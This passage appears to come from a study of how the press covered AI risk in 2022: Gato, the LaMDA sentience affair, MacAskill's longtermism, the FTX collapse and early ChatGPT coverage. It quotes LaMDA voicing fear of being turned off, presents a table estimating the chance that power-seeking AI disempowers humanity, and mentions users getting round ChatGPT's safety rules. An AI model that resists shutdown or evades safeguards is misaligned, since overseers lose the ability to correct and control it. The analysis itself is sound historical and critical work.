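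Researchers objected mainly to the claim about progress. In his newsletter article *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus argued that networks had been making the same kinds of baffling errors since 1988, and that success on some problems did not guarantee success on the rest. He quoted Murray Shanahan, who also worked at DeepMind and saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scale alone would be enough. Melissa Heikkilä wrote the most thorough correction, *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool about it*, for MIT Technology Review. She blamed de Freitas for setting off "breathless press coverage", and asked two of his co-authors whether Gato was a step towards AGI. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said only that "hopefully we get there someday".

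Two of the people Heikkilä interviewed made a different complaint, which belongs to the AI-ethics framing. Emmanuel Kahembwe, a robotics researcher and member of the group Black in AI, said that excitement over such models left other worthwhile research unfunded. Vilas Dhar, who ran a charitable foundation, thought that talk of AGI distracted people from "real problems that face us today". Dhar was objecting to optimism about AGI, but critics were also calling fear of extinction a distraction.

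### LaMDA, June 2022

The next big AI story reached far more people. On 11 June 2022 the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". The engineer was Blake Lemoine, and the AI was LaMDA, a large language model Google had designed for conversation.

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In the autumn of 2021 he began chatting with LaMDA as a routine test of whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. When he brought up religion, its replies turned to its rights and personhood, and he came to believe that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. He sent executives a document arguing this, and they rejected it. He also tried to find LaMDA a lawyer and spoke to staff of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and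 he took the story to the press.

Lemoine's main evidence was a transcript, which he published on the day of the Post's article. In it the program's answers describe a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death". Lemoine and a colleague had compiled it from several conversations. They said they had edited some of their own questions but none of the program's answers. A note in the internal version said they had also reordered some exchanges because the conversations wandered. They were more open about their editing than the Guardian had been with its GPT-3 essay, but readers still could not see what they had left out.

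The questions are a bigger problem than the editing. Early in the transcript, Lemoine tells the program that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks if that is true. A language model is likely to answer yes after that opening. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was only an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that she had never treated it as a person, so it had become the robot she wanted. He may be right, but if the program's answers depend on what the questioner wants, they aren't evidence for his view either.

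Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claim and found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Almost all outside experts agreed. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, compared Lemoine to the dog in the old record-company picture, which hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts", because the program only matched patterns from a huge store of human language. Emily Bender told Tiku that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-made text. These are strong arguments against taking LaMDA's words as testimony about its own experience. They don't prove that no such system could ever have experiences, because that would require an accepted theory of consciousness, and there was none.

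The story fits neither framing, because if Lemoine was right, the danger was that Google might be mistreating the program. In 2022 most commentators thought this was absurd, but four years later companies were arguing about it. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. In December, TechSpot reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, had called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" because he thought it would make them very hard to control.

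Critics soon turned the LaMDA story into one about ethics. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both of whom Google had fired, wrote in the Post on 17 June that they had warned the company in their work on stochastic parrots that people might believe AI was sentient. They now added that people who believe a product is sentient may blame it for the harm it does, rather than the company that built it. In a passage that Vicsek and colleagues quote, Gebru and Mitchell urged journalists to concentrate on "holding power to account" and to stop being dazzled by "seemingly magical AI systems".

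This argument holds whether or not LaMDA had feelings, and it gave reporters something they could investigate. Lemoine had made a similar point to Tiku, though few headlines were about it. He said that the technology would be amazing, but that other people might disagree with Google's choices about it and perhaps the company shouldn't be making all of them.

Christine Emba, a Post columnist, wrote on 15 June that humans might "finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues cite this as an example of the extreme fears that made up a very small part of the coverage. Her fear differed from Lemoine's, because a program can be dangerous without feeling anything, or sentient without being powerful. Alignment researchers had tried for years to keep the questions of sentience and danger separate.

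Google fired Lemoine on 22 July, saying he had persistently broken its employment and data security rules. It called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" and said it had spent many months trying to clear the matter up with him.

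## August to December 2022: longtermism, FTX and ChatGPT

### *What We Owe the Future*, August 2022

In August 2022, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism written for general readers. MacAskill and Toby Ord were among the founders of effective altruism. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, listed extracts or adapted essays in five publications, profiles in three others and 14 interviews. The philosopher Alice Crary, a critic of longtermism, described a "blitz of largely positive media attention" in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023).

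MacAskill's main worry about AI in the book is value lock-in rather than extinction. He fears that AGI could fix one set of values in place more or less for good. Confucianism was fairly obscure until it won favour under the Han dynasty, after which it stayed influential in China for over a thousand years. A regime that relied on AGI might last far longer, because people can copy software indefinitely without changing its aims. The Earthbound Report's review, *What we owe the future by William MacAskill* (2022), notes that MacAskill warns readers at this point of ideas that "will sound weird or sci-fi".

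In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance of AI systems taking over against everyone's wishes this century at around 3%, well below Ord's one in ten for a catastrophe from AI. He also objected to counting every takeover as an extinction, because the machines might carry on a civilisation of their own, and he considered it an open question how good or bad that would be.

Other longtermists found this much too calm. Eli Lifland, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), put the chance of a takeover at 35%. He reached that figure by breaking the catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

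| Step | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI capable of gaining power, at a feasible cost, by 2100 | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that only look safe | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

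The product of the estimates is about 35%. Cutting each estimate by a fifth would lower it to 9%, which is still three times MacAskill's figure.

Piper's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, explained why the disagreement matters. MacAskill expected people to learn how to give AI systems goals and then choose bad ones, so he wanted to improve society's values first. Most longtermists who worked on AI expected people to fail at giving the systems goals at all, in which case better values would not help. Piper agreed with them. The press was learning about longtermism from MacAskill, who was one of its less alarmed members; Piper wrote that most longtermists were scared, and found the absence of fear from the book "glaring".

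### An essay and two profiles

*The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill's own essay for the New York Times, discussed AI the most. He named advanced AI as "chief among" the neglected challenges and described two ways it could go wrong. Bad rulers could use it to entrench their power, or people could lose control of it and end up with as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. He called for new ways of governing AI, efforts to prevent arms races and research into how AI systems work. He cited Ord's one-in-six estimate for all existential risks together, but didn't give his own 3% estimate for an AI takeover.

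*Time* put effective altruism on its cover. In a very long article, *Want to Do More Good?*, Bajekal (2022) mentioned AI three times, each time as one item in a list. She wrote about how MacAskill lived on £26,000 a year and whether people have a duty to give, and she disclosed that she donated about 15% of her own pretax income. The article neither supported nor questioned the fear of AI.

*The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), in the New Yorker, gave AI a larger part, mainly as evidence of how the movement had changed. Under the headline, the magazine said that MacAskill's followers "fret about runaway A.I." and asked whether they had seen the threats clearly or lost their way. Lewis-Kraus reported that the movement's leaders had debated how to say that climate change was probably less important than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". He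 also found it convenient that a group of philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that humanity's best protectors were philosophers and computer scientists. His suspicion was fair, although experts who think the world needs more people in their field, as epidemiologists tend to, are sometimes right.

One other New York Times article that month took the forecasts seriously, a column by Kevin Roose on how fast AI was improving. Roose cited Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had raised her estimate of the chance of "transformative" AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Future Matters called the citation a marker of the "mainstreaming of AGI discourse".

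### The money

The movement itself interested reporters because of its growing wealth. According to Time, foundations aligned with effective altruism gave out more than $600 million in 2021, about four times as much as five years earlier. Most of the new wealth came from two men: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Time put their fortunes at $13.8 billion and $12.8 billion. Bankman-Fried had gone into a high-earning career after meeting MacAskill in 2012.

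Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely funded, made over $440 million in grants in 2021, with 28%, or roughly $123 million, going to longtermist causes. Bankman-Fried's new FTX Future Fund committed more than $130 million in its first four months, most of it to the same kinds of causes. Besides AI, longtermist grants paid for work on pandemics and for recruiting people to effective altruism.

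### Critics before the crash

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022) was one of the most detailed critical articles. It said the new funds focused on "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction", and it quoted Timnit Gebru, who thought it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on AGI. In her view, people were trying to justify spending billions on a science-fiction scenario while others starved. The article did not examine the reasons for expecting AGI or for doubting that people could control it.

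Its better arguments were about accountability. The charity evaluator GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 and estimated that this saved more than 36,000 lives. Nobody could produce a similar figure for alignment research. Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Cambridge and was by some definitions a longtermist, added that a few funders with a particular ideology picked the ideas they liked, so researchers had to "speak that language" to advance. If he was right, agreement among researchers was weaker evidence than it seemed, because doubters had more trouble getting funded.

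The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, also from October, attacked the "billionaire politics" behind the movement. Its reviewer listed "unleashed AI" among the threats in MacAskill's book but wrote far more about his hopes for economic growth, and described him as wanting AI to power a conquest of the cosmos. This portrayal of longtermists as too keen on AI contrasted with the other magazine's portrayal of them as too frightened of it. Both descriptions have some basis, because MacAskill feared the technology and also feared a long stagnation without it. In November the New Statesman (2022) accused him of "techno-determinism" and of valuing trillions of future people even if that meant mass death in the near term.

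MacAskill had already rejected that last charge in his New York Times essay, writing that longtermism did not require people to sacrifice the present because the best ways of helping people now and later overlapped remarkably. He told Bajekal that he felt much better about projects that looked good in both the short and the long term, and pointed out that the world spent far more on foreign humanitarian aid than on pandemic preparedness, AI safety and preventing nuclear war. Some critics said individuals should not be expected to fix the world's structural problems. He replied that this was partly right but gave well-off people an excuse to do nothing. In September he complained in The Atlantic's *Effective altruism's philosopher king just wants to be practical* (2022) that people seemed to think his views were justified only if he acted on the most extreme version of them.

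These replies defend his ethics, which most of the critics had attacked, but do little to show that AI is dangerous. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whose argument Future Matters summarised that summer, thought the case for acting didn't depend on those ethics, since a large risk to people alive today is reason enough.

### FTX, November 2022

In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX after reports about the finances of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Billions of dollars were missing because Alameda had been using customers' deposits. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

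The Future Fund connected FTX with AI risk. It listed AI among its main areas, and its grantees included an alignment researcher at Cornell and a group studying the law on AI and biosecurity. It had also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. In December the New York Times counted more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put into over 70 AI companies, laboratories and researchers because of concerns about the technology. Most of that was an investment in Anthropic.

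MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to the fund. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, reports that in March 2022 he texted Elon Musk about Musk's interest in buying Twitter and offered to put him in touch with Bankman-Fried. On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he was ashamed if the goodwill FTX had gained from his ideas had helped to launder fraud.

Articles over the next few weeks were overwhelmingly about the people and the money:

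- On 13 November the New York Times reported that the collapse had cast "a pall" on a philanthropic movement.
- *The good delusion* (2022), which the Economist's magazine 1843 published two days later, asked whether effective altruism had "broken bad". It opened with Carla Zoe Cremer, a German who had joined the movement as a student and later became one of its best-known internal critics.
- On 16 November Piper published in Vox the messages in which Bankman-Fried told her that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.
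- The Washington Post's headline on 17 November called effective altruism "the do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny". The reporter was Nitasha Tiku, who had broken the LaMDA story.
- Lewis-Kraus returned to the subject in the New Yorker on 1 December to ask how much the movement's leaders had known.
- Dylan Matthews, in Vox on 12 December, blamed the movement's willingness to take huge risks for the sake of huge donations.

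Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant to Future Perfect, the Vox section where Piper and Matthews worked, so Vox had its own connection to disclose. Future Perfect was one of the few places in the mainstream press that regularly explained the case for worrying about AI, and in August it had published Piper's article on the two factions.

Timnit Gebru came closest to attacking the concern itself. In a Wired article, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", she argued that money from Bankman-Fried, Musk and other rich men had shaped AI research in ways that harmed marginalised people. Donors who said they feared AGI had helped pay for the laboratories trying to build it. This objection is more serious than guilt by association, and it should trouble alignment researchers most, because if they are right about the danger, funding a race to build AGI is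 a worse mistake than she said. But it is an objection to what the donors did about the risk, and it leaves open whether the risk is real.

People who had followed alignment researchers' argument about capable AI systems and the difficulty of controlling them learned nothing new about AI from FTX's collapse. Hawking had given a version of that argument before FTX existed. But anyone who worried about AI mainly because they trusted a group of clever, careful people had good reason to worry less after November 2022, since many of that group had badly misjudged a man they knew. Newspapers had rarely set out the argument itself, so most readers who had thought about AI risk at all were probably relying on that kind of trust.

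### The first days of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, the same day that Wired published Gebru's article. ChatGPT was a large language model that anyone could talk to for free on a web page, and more than a million people signed up within five days. The first articles about it covered many dangers, nearly all of them immediate.

The Guardian reported on 4 December that professors, programmers and journalists could be out of a job within a few years. Dan Gillmor, a journalism professor, had given ChatGPT one of his assignments and thought the result deserved a good grade. An explainer the next day asked in its headline whether the program could replace humans. In the New York Times, Roose called it the best chatbot ever released to the public. He reported that users had found ways round its safety rules, and wondered whether it might be a precursor to mass unemployment or just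 a clever toy for students and people making jokes on Twitter. Paul Krugman, the paper's economics columnist, asked on 6 December whether robots would take skilled jobs.

Stephen Marche wrote in the Atlantic that day that the college essay was dead. The Verge reported that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because so many were wrong but looked right. On 8 December Bloomberg and the Intercept published articles on bias in ChatGPT. The Intercept's reporter asked it for code to decide which travellers were security risks, and it wrote code that gave higher risk scores to people from countries such as Syria and Iraq.

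These articles revived the warnings about GPT-3 and those of the stochastic parrots paper, with unemployment again among the main concerns. None of them was about extinction. The closest statements that week were not in the newspapers but on Twitter, where Musk wrote on 3 December that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Altman's example of the danger was cybersecurity, but he added that real AGI might arrive within a decade and that its risks also needed to be taken extremely seriously.

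### How coverage changed after the release

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, using 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The sample excludes sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times and Washington Post, but includes the Daily Mail, Fox News and five Indian sites. This makes it a useful check on Vicsek and colleagues' study of three American papers.

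The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over six times as many. The study's abstract reports a tenfold rise in attention, which its own counts don't support. Even the sixfold rise could be somewhat too high, because the researchers gathered the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

Ryazanov and colleagues ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, a theft or a catastrophe. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two researchers then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the release and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither.

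| Share of danger-related sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger, first coder | 35% | 64% |
| AI is the source of danger, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |
| The threat is broad or unspecified, first coder | 13% | 28% |
| The threat is broad or unspecified, second coder | 16% | 30.5% |

Before ChatGPT, about two thirds of the sentences that mentioned AI and danger together did not describe AI as the cause of the danger. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change to mentions of fraud and abuse, from cheating in exams to more convincing email scams, and to references to unspecified "AI risks". Some of these unspecified references may have been to extinction, but the coding can't show how many.

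Other results suggest that the existential-risk framing did not gain much ground as a share of coverage. Labels for warnings tripled as a share of all labels, but those for catastrophe, killing and destruction did not change by a statistically significant amount. About 1.9% of articles mentioned AGI in each period, which was 15 articles before the release and 100 after. Fifteen is very few for six months on 18 of the world's busiest news sites, especially since that period included the LaMDA affair, *What We Owe the Future* and the fall of FTX. Readers of those sites were more likely to see AI used to make pictures of celebrities. Of the 190 sentences from before the release that described AI as if it could think or speak, more than 20% were about image generators, typically showing what AI "thinks" a famous person will look like at 70.

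The study compares two half-years, so it can't show when the alarm began. The second half-year includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google that May to speak about the dangers. Those events may have caused much of the increase in warnings, months after the articles about homework.

The same problem affects *Less hype, more drama* (2025), by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that journalists treated the advance of AI as inevitable but left open whether it would turn out well or badly. Ten of the 40 months in their sample came after ChatGPT's release, and some of the most familiar existential comparisons date from those months. For example, the Center for AI Safety published its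 statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war on 30 May 2023.
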